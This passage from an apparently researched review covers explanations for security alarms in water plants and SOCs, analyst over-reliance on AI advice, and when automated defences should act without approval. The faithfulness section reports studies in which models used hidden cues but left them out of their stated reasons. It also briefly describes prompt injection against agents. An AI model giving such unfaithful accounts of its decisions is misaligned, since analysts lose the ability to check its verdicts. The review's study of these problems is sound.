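Since 2024, researchers have tried to build the connections between sensors and actuators into the explanation. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) extends the kind of formula that LIME uses, adding a weight for each pair of readings to the weight for each reading. The formula can therefore show that a low chlorine reading and a fast pump matter more together than separately. In SWaT attacks on several components at once, the method ranked a manipulated component first 25% of the time, compared with 10% for SHAP. However, the detector had caught only eight such attacks, and over all SWaT attacks the two methods were almost equally poor.

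Homaei, Tarif and colleagues (2025) went further in *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security in Water Systems*. Their software maps which components affect which, using the order of events, physical rules and the plant's control logic. It then predicts each reading from its causes and looks for the one that breaks its usual relationship. In the worked example, the pump is running fast and the chlorine reading is low. The chlorine reading would look suspicious because the extra chemical from the pump should have raised it. The pump's speed would not look suspicious because a low chlorine reading should make the pump run fast.

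In one SWaT attack on a tank-level sensor, SHAP attributed the alarm to a flow meter, while the causal model identified the level sensor. Across three datasets, the causal model ranked the right component first 78% of the time, compared with 45% for SHAP and 42% for LIME. On SWaT, its accuracy was 89% for attacks on a single component, 76% for attacks on several components and 68% for stealthy attacks. Homaei and colleagues warn that the software may infer a false connection between two components if something unmeasured affects both, so an expert has to check its map of connections.

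Evangelatos and colleagues object that such a map is often impossible to recover in a plant with feedback loops and incomplete measurements. Their 2026 method records which components vary together, but not which one is the cause. It gives unusual combinations of readings a high "energy" and scores each component by how sharply the energy changes when its reading does. On SWaT, the top-ranked component was almost always correct once the model included enough of the plant. They compared their method only with GNNExplainer, a method for explaining one type of neural network, which nearly always chose the wrong component. It is unclear whether their method would beat a causal model. Staff would still need to know the control logic and the order of events to separate causes from effects.

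Mishra and colleagues still replace readings, but with more realistic values. To test a chlorine reading, their software finds the three normal periods when the rest of the plant was most similar to its current state, and substitutes the chlorine values from those periods. They also proved a limit on the error that ordinary replacement can introduce. The limit grows with the detector's sensitivity to the sensor and with the difference between the sensor's usual values and the values that fit the current state of the plant. The error can therefore be largest where components depend closely on each other, as they do in water treatment.

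The results of these studies are hard to compare, as SHAP's own scores show:

| Study and test | Measure | SHAP | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avdalović and colleagues, all detected SWaT attacks | Right component first | 6% | 7% |
| Avdalović and colleagues, SWaT attacks on several components | Right component first | 10% | 25% |
| Avdalović and colleagues, WADI attacks on one component | Right component first | 71% | 56% |
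| Homaei and colleagues, three datasets | Right component first | 45% | 78% |
| Mishra and colleagues, SWaT | Share of manipulated components in the top three | 5.5% | 54% |

The same method scored from about 6% to 71%, depending on the data, the detector, the timing and how successes were counted. A supplier's claim of 78% accuracy therefore does not show that its product is better than one with 54%. Comparisons within a study are more informative, but the researchers who ran each test had also designed the new method. An infrastructure owner could learn more by altering a few recorded readings from its own plant and checking whether the software finds them. Mishra and colleagues did this with data from a working blast furnace and report that their method consistently found the altered sensors, though they do not give a success rate.

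A correct explanation can also come too late to be useful. In one SWaT attack reported in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), the explanation correctly included the manipulated valve, but the alarm came more than eleven minutes after the attack began and 18 seconds before it ended. In another, the alarm came 18 minutes after the attack ended, and the explanation left out the manipulated level sensor. Attackers may also target the detectors and explanations.

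### Does a written reason reflect how the model decided?

A language model can put an explanation into ordinary sentences, which makes it easier to read but not necessarily more accurate. One option is to calculate the attribution scores with a separate method and use the language model only to describe them. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) does this in medicine, and splits the text into individual claims so that each can be checked against a source. At the water works, such a check would catch a model that named the wrong sensor from the list, but not an error in the list itself, so the text could still attribute the alarm to the healthy flow meter.

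A language model's explanation of its own verdict is harder to check because there is no list of scores to compare with the text. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a system for sorting SOC alarms in which an investigator proposes a verdict, a reviewer challenges it, and a language model acting as judge decides. The judge receives the original alarm, the collected evidence and both arguments, and is instructed to examine the evidence before weighing the arguments. If its written reason cites a login record, an analyst can open the record and see whether it supports the verdict. The automatic screenshots at the university SOC made this kind of check easier. However, even a genuine record that supports the verdict may not have influenced it.

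Experiments have found this gap in language models. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises work in which Turpin and colleagues gave models hidden cues to the answer. The models often used the cues but left them out of their explanations. Chen and colleagues later found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, also often failed to mention hints that had clearly influenced them. In a SOC, a model might close an alarm because someone had noted on the ticket that it was harmless, then write a convincing explanation based on network traffic that doesn't mention the note.

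Checking each claim does not guarantee an accurate explanation either. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained models so that the internal data behind their explanations would match the results of an automatic checker. The match reached 98.6% in a programming test. The explanations were fluent and their structured claims were correct, but the prose described algorithms unrelated to the code.

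A more optimistic paper from 2026, cited in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026), makes a "positive case for faithfulness" on the grounds that models' explanations of themselves help to predict their behaviour. That finding is compatible with the hidden-cue experiments, because an explanation can be a good guide to how a model usually treats a type of alarm and still omit what decided a particular case. Even a partial guide can help an analyst decide when to double-check the model.

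Engineers can test a stated reason by changing the evidence it cites. If the stated reason for closing an alarm is that the login came from the contractor's usual address, they can substitute an unfamiliar address and run the model again. If the verdict changes, the address mattered. If it stays the same, the address may have been irrelevant, or the other evidence may have been enough without it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available tests rely on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions depending on the task and model. It describes the measurement of faithfulness as an open problem.

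Until a better test exists, analysts are safer treating a written reason as a set of claims to check than as a record of how the model decided. Checking matters most for alarms the model dismisses. In the SOC system with the judge, a "false positive" verdict closes the alarm, and a person may never read the reason.

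## Do explanations help people follow the right alarms and reject the wrong ones?

An operator who sees an accurate explanation may still make the wrong decision. A useful explanation lowers over-reliance (following the system when it is wrong) without raising under-reliance (rejecting it when it is right). The clearest evidence on whether explanations do this comes from outside security, because the security experiments either gave every group explanations or changed several things at once.

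### Why trust and accuracy are not enough

Suppose an AI assistant in a security operations center gives verdicts on 100 alarms and is right about 80 of them. Analysts see the verdicts alone, with a persuasive explanation, or with an explanation that makes mistakes easier to spot. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Verdict only | Persuasive explanation | Explanation that exposes mistakes |
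|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts that analysts follow | 60 of 80 | 76 of 80 | 62 of 80 |
| Wrong verdicts that analysts reject | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Alarms judged correctly | 72% | 82% | 78% |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 70% | 20% |
| Under-reliance | 25% | 5% | 22.5% |
| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 4.5 |

The persuasive explanation produces the most trust and the highest accuracy, but over-reliance rises from 40% to 70%. Accuracy improves only because the assistant is usually right, so analysts who agree with it more often are right more often. An analyst who accepted every verdict without checking it would score 80%, compared with 72% for analysts who thought about each one.

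The persuasive explanation prevents 16 wrongful rejections but causes 6 wrongful acceptances. It therefore does net harm if a wrongful acceptance is more than about 2.7 times as harmful as a wrongful rejection. If the assistant's mistakes are attacks it calls harmless, a wrongful acceptance is probably much more harmful than that.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The plainest display gave only the AI's overall advice. The richest added separate assessments of the car's photos and its specifications, with a written explanation of each. People's accuracy was 61.8% with the plainest display and 66.9% with the richest, both below the 75% they would have scored by copying the AI every time. With the richest display, people followed right advice more often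 (77.4% against 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%).

On their own, the written explanations raised the rate at which participants followed right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% and had no clear effect on how often they rejected wrong advice. The separate photo and specification assessments did more harm. When the two agreed, participants who could see this rejected only 25% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% for participants who couldn't. The agreement was no evidence that the advice was right, because the researchers had chosen cars for which the advice was equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed. Both assessments also came from the same model, much like two detectors that read the same chlorine sensor.

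Researchers have developed measures that separate these effects. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which had participants answer first, then see the AI's advice, then keep or change their answer. The first answer shows whether the advice changed anything, since a person who agrees with the AI may have held the same view already. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they start out wrong and the AI is right. An analyst who switches on 15 of 20 such alarms scores 75%. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their answer when they start out right and the AI is wrong. An analyst who does so on six of ten such alarms scores 60%. A good explanation raises at least one of these scores without lowering the other.

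Asking people for their own answer first may change how much they rely on the AI, so these scores may not apply to a SOC where analysts see the AI's verdict from the start. Also, 20 of the 22 studies tested lay people, who may be more prone to automation bias than experts doing their own work, so the results may overstate the problem in a control room. Raees and Papangelis list explanations based on input features or similar examples among the methods that had no effect on appropriate reliance.

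### Experiments with security alarms

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four styles of explanation on a mock SOC dashboard. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a security background each sorted 16 alerts, four in each style, into real threats, harmless anomalies and false positives. Every alert came with an AI recommendation. One style showed the AI's confidence as a bar, and another gave a written rationale of two or three sentences. The counterfactual style stated what would have changed the recommendation and, for some alerts, had sliders for trying other values. The hybrid style showed a confidence bar with a rationale that participants could open underneath.

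| Style | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) | Decisions changed after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

Participants were more accurate with the hybrid and counterfactual explanations than with the other two styles. The difference in accuracy between the hybrid and the counterfactuals could be due to chance, but the counterfactuals took more effort to use. Participants made only 96 decisions with each style, so the gap between 82% and 65% amounts to about 16 alerts.

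We can't tell from these results whether any of the explanation styles helped, because participants never saw a recommendation without an explanation. The confidence bar is the closest to a no-explanation condition, but a confidence score can itself make people more willing to follow a recommendation. Rajhans also doesn't separate the alerts the AI got right from those it got wrong, so the hybrid may have helped people spot the AI's mistakes, or it may only have persuaded them to agree with an AI that was usually right.

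The trust scores don't settle this either. Rajhans labels them "trust calibration", but the questionnaire behind them gives a higher score for more trust, whether or not that trust is deserved. The share of changed decisions includes changes for the worse as well as the better. Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted written rationales uncritically, which would be over-reliance, but doesn't say how often. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, and calls the resulting design advice preliminary.

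Bono's phishing trial at Microsoft included a control group and counted mistakes separately for right and wrong AI verdicts. Analysts who saw the AI's verdicts missed far more of the attacks it had wrongly cleared than the control group did. The written reasons may not have caused this, because the same analysts also saw the verdicts, the AI's accuracy figures and a reordered queue. Some analysts may never have opened the reasons, which were in a separate text file, while the verdicts were on the main screen. Measuring the effect of the reasons would have required another group that saw the verdicts without them.

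Software can also lay out the evidence without giving a verdict. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that picks the most relevant information about an alert and uses SHAP scores to show how that information counts for and against each type of attack. The assistant learned what to pick by imitating simulated analysts. In a test, thirteen people, only one of whom had used an intrusion detection system before, classified four alerts under each of three conditions.

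| | All the data | ContextBuddy's selection only | Selection, with the option to see the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 34 of 52 (65.4%) | 45 of 52 (86.5%) | 34 of 52 (65.4%) |
| Average time per alert | 187 seconds | 142 seconds | 183 seconds |
| Average trust in the explanations | 5.23 | 4.95 | 4.94 |

Seven of the 11 extra correct answers came from one kind of alert, a harmless event that the underlying model tended to mistake for an attack. Seven people classified it correctly when they saw only the selected data, compared with none when they saw all of it. The gain disappeared when participants could choose to see the rest of the data, perhaps because they found conflicting evidence and lacked the expertise to resolve it. They were probably also tired, as this condition always came last.

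Participants had SHAP scores in all three conditions, so the experiment tested whether selecting information helps, rather than whether explaining it does. Participants were much more accurate with the selection than with all the data, but their trust was slightly lower, so an owner who chose between these two displays by asking people which one they trusted might choose the worse one. The AI also still influences analysts when it withholds its verdict. If it leaves out the one log entry that reveals an attack, an analyst who sees only its selection will miss the attack.

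### What operators and analysts want from explanations

The evidence from control rooms covers operators' opinions of explanations, not the decisions they make with them. In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues describe a dashboard they built for a 900-megawatt unit of the Boxberg power plant in Germany. It displays anomalies that a neural network found in the plant's stored data, along with several explanations of each. At a workshop in September 2023, they showed it to operators and interviewed five of them for about 15 minutes each. The five included trainees and people with decades of experience. Some worked in the control room, and others were field operators, who inspect and fix problems out in the plant.

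The operators gave their highest rating to a chart showing how much each sensor signal had contributed to the anomaly, because it would help them decide where to send a colleague. They also liked seeing the actual readings beside the expected ones, which their existing screens didn't show directly, and a list of related alarms, which saved them a search. They said similar past cases would be most useful if someone had already found the cause. All of them thought AI should only alert them to anomalies and never intervene by itself.

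The contribution chart, the operators' favourite explanation, adds up the network's errors for each sensor. When Fung and colleagues tested a similar ranking on attacks, it usually put the wrong component first. During an attack, the chart could therefore often lead operators to send a colleague to a healthy device. It may work better for the plant faults that Dix and colleagues had in mind, but they didn't measure this. The researchers came from the plant's owner, LEAG, and the automation supplier ABB, so politeness may also have influenced the operators' feedback.

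The operators were more doubtful about a button for confirming or rejecting each anomaly. Engineers could use the responses to retrain the model, but the operators worried that "chronic dissenters" would reject everything and the dashboard would stop showing real anomalies.

SOC practitioners also liked explanations at first, but had doubts once they considered how they would use them. Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners, recruited between November 2021 and September 2022, for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*. Most participants were more concerned about whether machine learning gave the right answers, and above all about false alarms, than about how it reached them. Researchers had commonly assumed that security teams avoided machine learning because they couldn't see how it reached its answers. Participants did find its output hard to interpret,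 but the same was true of hand-written detection rules, especially complicated ones written by someone else.

The researchers then described four kinds of explanation: highlighted features, a confidence score, similar examples, and highlights from the history of the file or address in question. Between 14 and 16 of the 18 participants initially thought each kind would help, and two thought none would be enough. Ten wanted to use explanations to check whether the model was right, and nine wanted to use them to understand the attack. Nobody thought a confidence score would help them understand the attack.

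Most research on explanations had focused on checking the model, but many participants also needed to know what the attacker was doing and what to do next. At the water works, an analyst who learns that an odd login time triggered the alarm still has to find out what the intruder changed. Participants also worried that explanations would give them more to read or lead them to dismiss a real attack. One said, "I don't know anyone who doesn't investigate before reacting." If analysts investigate anyway, an explanation helps only if it shortens the investigation or improves its result.

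Later work mostly agrees. According to a recent survey cited by Ndichu and colleagues, explanations are most valuable when they fit into analysts' existing work. The most persistent obstacles are poor integration with other tools, formats that don't correspond to security concepts, and delays during live investigations. Ndichu and colleagues also describe a system by Kaneko and colleagues that gives a language model details of the network protocol and other context before the model writes an explanation. Analysts judged its explanations more accurate and more useful for deciding what to do than those of a baseline model.

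Analysts at the university SOC took to the AI companion once it showed screenshots of its sources, which fits this too. One of them told Banstola and colleagues that they would need to see "the pathway" to its conclusion to trust it more. These are still mostly reports of what analysts want or prefer, and analysts in such interviews would probably also approve of the persuasive explanation in the invented example.

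### Explanations that are easy to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) proposes that people weigh, not necessarily consciously, whether checking the AI is worth the effort. They can do the task themselves, verify the AI's answer, or accept it unchecked. If reading the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, many people will accept the answer unchecked. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

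The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was usually right 80% of the time. Some saw only its answer, and others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall.

- In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance and raised overall accuracy.
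- Written directions, such as "left, up, right", worked no better than giving no explanation, probably because people had to trace the route themselves.
- When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version.
- People over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

This account may explain why the explanations in the used-car experiment didn't help people reject wrong advice. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the explanations described how the AI reached its advice but gave people no new way to check that advice against the car. The account may also explain why screenshots were popular at the university SOC. An analyst can check a screenshot in seconds, but checking a ranked list of 51 components may require a phone call or a walk to the pump.

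The main weakness of the maze studies is that the explanation always contained visible proof of the AI's mistake. In an alarm explanation, an attribution that blames a healthy flow meter looks just as tidy as one that correctly blames the chlorine sensor. In Bono's trial, the researchers deliberately removed any obvious conflict between the false reasons and the emails. A maze also has a definite answer that anyone can verify, unlike many alarms. The studies are therefore good evidence that easy checking can reduce over-reliance, but not that ordinary alarm explanations are easy to check.

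### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* divides the remedies for over-reliance into those that help people understand the AI and those that make them consider the evidence for themselves. The second group includes cognitive forcing functions, which make people reflect, for example by having them commit to an answer before they see the AI's or wait before they can read the explanation. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), these measures originated in fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty judgements.

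Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that forced reflection made people less likely to accept an AI's wrong answers, but Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that it also made them less likely to accept right ones. It therefore reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. The most effective versions were also the most frustrating to use, and SOC analysts under pressure may look for a way around a step that frustrates them.

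Later results are mixed. Raees and Papangelis list forced reflection among the methods that improve appropriate reliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forced reflection failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help most. Singh and colleagues caution that delaying a recommendation may cause under-reliance among experienced analysts who already distrust AI.

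Bono's control group gives some reason to try forced reflection in a SOC, since analysts who had not seen the AI's verdict caught most of the attacks that it labeled safe. But those analysts never saw the verdict afterward, so it is unclear how many would have kept their correct answers if they had. Answering first also takes time, and a SOC with thousands of alarms a day could not require it for every alarm. It would be easier to justify for the few where a wrong dismissal could let an attacker reach a pump or a breaker.

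### Tracking trust during the work

Most of these experiments compare average results between displays. A system could instead try to detect misplaced trust as it happens and respond with an explanation, warning or correction. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) presents a testbed for this, built around a chatbot. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks rather than security tasks, and the system recorded 144 steps.

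At each step, the software estimates the person's trust in the chatbot and the chatbot's trustworthiness, both from 0 to 1, and subtracts trustworthiness from trust. It labels a difference above a small threshold (0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task) over-trust, and a difference below the negative of that threshold under-trust. The trust estimate depends mostly on whether the person accepts the chatbot's responses, and less on ratings. The trustworthiness estimate starts at 0.925, the language model's score on a general knowledge test. An observer then lowers or raises it by recording flaws or improvements, some of which the researchers introduced on purpose.

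In one legal session, the participant's trust started at 0.658, so the software reported under-trust before the chatbot had done anything, as it did in every session. An injected flaw soon lowered the chatbot's score to 0.730, while the participant's trust rose to 0.876. The gap of 0.146 counted as over-trust. Another flaw widened the gap to 0.384, and the participant's trust fell only at the next step, after they had rated the flawed response.

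When the software detected over-trust, it displayed a warning to verify the output carefully because the system could make mistakes. The warning alone left the trust estimate unchanged on 21 of 26 such steps. Adding explanations narrowed the gap between the person's estimated trust and the chatbot's score on only one of four over-trust steps, and raised the person's trust further on the other three. Corrections narrowed the gap on all six steps, partly because the software raised the chatbot's score whenever someone corrected a response.

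Ding and colleagues did not design the study to test cause and effect, and four explanations are too few to judge explanations in general. The testbed also measures the distance between two estimates, each of which may be wrong, rather than whether people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. A general knowledge score is a poor starting point for a detector at a waterworks. A SOC version would need data on how often the system had been right about that kind of alarm on that network, and such data are hard to collect when confirmed attacks are so rare.

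## When should an automated defence act without waiting for a person?

Analysts may judge an alarm better if they reach their own verdict before seeing the AI's, but this gives an intruder more time. An automated defence can avoid that delay. Whether it should act without waiting for a person depends mainly on how much harm an attack would do while the person decides, and how much harm a mistaken response would do.

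### The case for speed

Attackers have begun to use AI agents for work they once did by hand. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that the agency had responded to numerous such intrusions in the United States by November 2026, including some at critical infrastructure organisations. The agents use familiar techniques and exploit familiar weaknesses, but they work faster and reach more targets than people do. SANS estimates that AI attackers gain higher privileges and move between machines about 47 times as fast as human attackers. At that rate, a step that takes a person eight hours would take an AI agent about ten minutes.

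Defenders can easily be slower than that, because the analyst may have a long queue and some utilities have nobody on shift at night. In *From manual response to machine-speed defense*, a commentary on public services and utilities, Bimonte (2026) argues that security depends mainly on closing the gap between seeing a threat and stopping it. Eddy (2026) reports in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that CISA now urges faster containment and authorisation in advance.

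An attack can unfold more slowly than the speed of its individual steps suggests. In one incident that SANS describes, an attacking agent issued about 20,000 commands, but four days passed between its first reconnaissance and the full attack. A defender who noticed it on the first day would have had time to think, but might have had only minutes if they noticed it on the fourth.

### The case for waiting

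A mistaken automated response can cause the same harm as an attack, such as cutting off a district's water. Most alarms at a typical plant are false, so a defence that acted on all of them would interrupt service far more often than intruders do.

Physical processes also often leave time for a person to respond. Treated water may sit in a tank for hours before it reaches customers, and the plant's safety systems may stop the pump before the dose becomes dangerous. Meanwhile, the operator can test a sample or call the contractor whose password someone used.

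An attacker can also set off the defence on purpose. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a SANS research paper, describes how an intruder could create enough suspicious activity to make a security system lock out its own organisation. In Enriquez's test network, Microsoft's automated defence disabled all 18 user accounts, including the administrator's, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026). The test shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work on a network where the owner had tuned the defence.

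### Comparing the cost of delay with the cost of a mistake

Suppose an alarm at the water works has a 30% chance of being a real attack. An attack would do $20,000 of harm a minute, and a person needs ten minutes to decide whether to act. Waiting for that decision costs an average of $60,000 (0.3 × $20,000 × 10). Acting at once avoids that loss, but 70% of the time the alarm is false and the action is a mistake.

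| Action | Cost if mistaken | Average cost of acting at once | Average cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock an account | $50,000 | $35,000 | $60,000 | Act at once |
| Isolate a controller | $2 million | $1.4 million | $60,000 | Wait |

In general, let p be the probability of an attack, h the harm per minute, t the minutes a person takes, and M the cost of a mistaken action. Acting at once is cheaper when

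(1 − p) × M < p × h × t

With these figures, automation wins for any action that costs less than about $86,000 if mistaken.

Whether to wait depends on how long a person takes to decide. If an analyst can decide about the account in five minutes, waiting costs $30,000 and becomes the better choice. For the controller, waiting remains cheaper until the decision takes nearly four hours. A utility with nobody available for eight hours overnight would lose $2.9 million on average by waiting, so it could reasonably automate the isolation at night and require approval during the day. Paying someone to be on call would probably be cheaper than either.

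M, the cost of a mistaken action, is lower when the action is easy to reverse. If the help desk can undo a mistaken lock quickly enough to cut its cost from $50,000 to $5,000, locking the account immediately is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack exceeds about 2.4%, rather than 20%. M also grows with the number of machines affected. A wrongly locked account inconveniences one person, but an error in a widely used security product can stop many organisations at the same time, as happened in the CrowdStrike outage of 2024.

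The example depends on several assumptions:

- The person always decides correctly.
- The action stops all further harm. If the intruder has a second account and the lock prevents only half the harm, acting at once saves $30,000 and costs $35,000, so waiting wins.
- Harm starts with the alarm and grows steadily. In reality, an intruder may do nothing for days and then encrypt every file within an hour, and an overfilling tank does no damage until it overflows.
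- The 30% figure is right. For the earlier plant alarm, with its 0.17% chance of being real, waiting would cost about $340 and locking the account at once about $50,000.

The cost threshold for a single alarm determines whether a response is worthwhile at all. This comparison concerns only whether to delay it.

### When the person is often wrong

The first assumption matters most because the experiments on automation bias show that people often make mistakes. Suppose when a person dismisses a real attack, it continues for another eight hours and does a further $9.6 million of harm. The person may also approve an action when there is no attack.

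| How the person decides | Account: wait | Account: act at once | Controller: wait | Controller: act at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correctly | $60,000 | $35,000 | $60,000 | $1.4 million |
| Dismisses 20% of real attacks, approves 10% of false alarms | $640,000 | $35,000 | $776,000 | $1.4 million |
| Wrong half the time in both cases | $1.5 million | $35,000 | $2.2 million | $1.4 million |
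| Approves everything | $95,000 | $35,000 | $1.46 million | $1.4 million |

Waiting for a fairly careful person is cheaper than isolating the controller at once, even if that person dismisses one attack in five. Waiting for someone who decides no better than a coin toss is more expensive, assuming a dismissed attack continues for eight hours before somebody else notices it. If somebody noticed it after two hours, waiting would cost about $1.1 million and would be cheaper than isolating the controller at once.

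Waiting for a person is worthwhile only if they can contribute something, usually information that the software lacks, such as an operator's water sample. An analyst who reads the software's own summary and clicks "approve" probably contributes nothing. If the person approves everything, the approval step prevents no mistakes and adds only the $60,000 cost of the delay, though it may still look like a safeguard in the utility's procedures.

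One compromise is for the system to announce the action and carry it out unless somebody objects. A two-minute delay before locking the account would cost $12,000 on average. The delay would pay for itself if it let an analyst stop more than about a third of the mistaken locks without stopping any correct ones.

### From levels of automation to permission for each action

Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale of automation has ten levels, from a computer that gives no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. At level 5 the computer acts if a person approves, at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes within a limited time, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person.

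A single level of automation is too crude for a system that does several jobs. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out, each of which can be automated to a different degree. The water works could let software collect and analyse every chlorine reading and suggest a response, but leave the pump entirely to the operator. The paper proposes choosing the level by its effects on human performance first, then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

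The choice of action can be partly automated. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues describe GridOptions, a tool for power-grid control rooms that gives operators evidence for and against several options. Operators don't have to accept or reject a single recommendation, which may make them less likely to rely on the tool too much or too little. GridOptions supports grid management, where the usual problems are faults and congestion, so it is not evidence of how this approach would work during an attack.

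The models are better at describing what a machine is allowed to do than at predicting what people will do. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber, an earlier critic, that the models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that researchers should study real working conditions more. An owner who chooses "human approval" from a scale still has to find out whether the people approving actions check them first.

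Current schemes for AI agents still use levels, but their labels conflict. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) summarises a scheme from Amazon Web Services in which "supervised" agents work by themselves once a person has started them. In a Cloud Security Alliance scheme, a person approves a "supervised" agent's whole plan, and the agent then carries out the steps as a batch. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) uses the same word for an agent that needs approval for every action. An infrastructure owner who buys a "supervised" product should therefore ask exactly what a person approves. Approving a whole plan is quicker than approving each action, but a tired analyst could agree to lock a contractor's account without noticing that another step in the plan stops a pump.

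Zeltser's matrix, published in August 2026, has five levels:

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nothing | All the work |
| Advisory | Recommends an action | Carries it out |
| Supervised | Carries out each action once approved | Approves each action beforehand |
| Conditional | Acts alone within set limits | Handles the exceptions |
| Independent | Acts alone | Audits the actions afterwards |

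In a summary for SANS, Zeltser places the largest jump in authority between the Supervised level and the Conditional level, the first at which the AI acts without approval for each action.

An owner sets the level separately for reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. A change counts as writing if the AI can undo all of it itself, without a saved copy, and as deleting if it can't. Isolating a machine counts as writing because the AI can reconnect it. Killing a suspicious program counts as deleting because it erases the program's memory, which may be the only evidence of what the attacker did.

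This test works less well for physical equipment. Software can reconnect an isolated pump controller with one command, so isolating it would count as writing, but the command can't remove the dirty groundwater that entered the mains while the pressure was low. Zeltser's second test covers this gap: a person should approve an action if nobody could undo it before the damage spreads. The owner should also consider the "blast radius", meaning how much harm a wrong action could do. Both judgements depend on the plant, so a supplier can't make them through default settings.

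Zeltser illustrates the matrix with an invented entry for isolating computers. At first an analyst approves every isolation, and a senior responder must approve any that involves a server or more than five workstations. After three months of accurate isolations, the AI may isolate up to five workstations per incident without approval if its confidence is high. Two false isolations in a quarter are grounds for revoking that permission. Every permission also has an expiry date, after which the AI needs approval again until a named person renews it. A major change to the model also prompts a review of the permission.

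A quarter without errors may be weak evidence. If the AI has made 20 isolations, all correct, its true error rate could still be as high as about 14%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. A small utility may not have 20 isolations in several years. The limits on what the AI may do therefore matter more than its record, at least at first.

Zeltser also recommends requiring approval for costly or irreversible actions whenever an agent reads emails, web pages or other material that outsiders can write. An attacker can hide instructions in such text, a technique called prompt injection, and the agent may then carry out any action it has permission to take.

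### What automated defences do today

Microsoft has published the most detail about a deployed system. Its Defender software combines signals from devices, accounts and email into a single incident, and contains the accounts and machines that an attacker appears to control. According to Microsoft, it can do the following without approval:

- block other machines from communicating with a suspicious device
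- cut a compromised device off from most of the network, a feature still in preview
- disable a user account
- restrict what a compromised account can do on protected machines.

The published successes come from ordinary business networks. Microsoft (2025) reports that automated containment helped stop the spread of Akira ransomware at a small or medium-sized manufacturer. Microsoft (2026) reports that an attacker at a large educational institution tried to distribute ransomware through the settings that Windows administrators push out to many machines, and that Defender stopped it before encryption began.

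The case with the most detailed timing is from QNET, a direct-selling company. An employee opened a malicious file, and Microsoft Defender isolated the workstation 128 seconds after the first detection. According to Microsoft's timeline, the software spent 102 seconds gathering and assessing evidence and 26 isolating the machine. Nothing else malicious happened on the machine afterwards. An analyst might have taken far longer, but we can't tell from this case what the intruder would have achieved in the meantime. A vendor is also unlikely to publish a case in which its product isolated the wrong machine.

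Other suppliers are giving software similar authority. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes an agent that contains suspected account takeovers in Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace when its confidence is high.

The main published measure of error comes from Microsoft, which says that it keeps the precision of its containment actions at 99% or higher, based on production data. This means that up to about one containment in a hundred may be a mistake. The figure does not measure how many attacks Defender misses, and Microsoft's own software and experts decide which cases count as correct.

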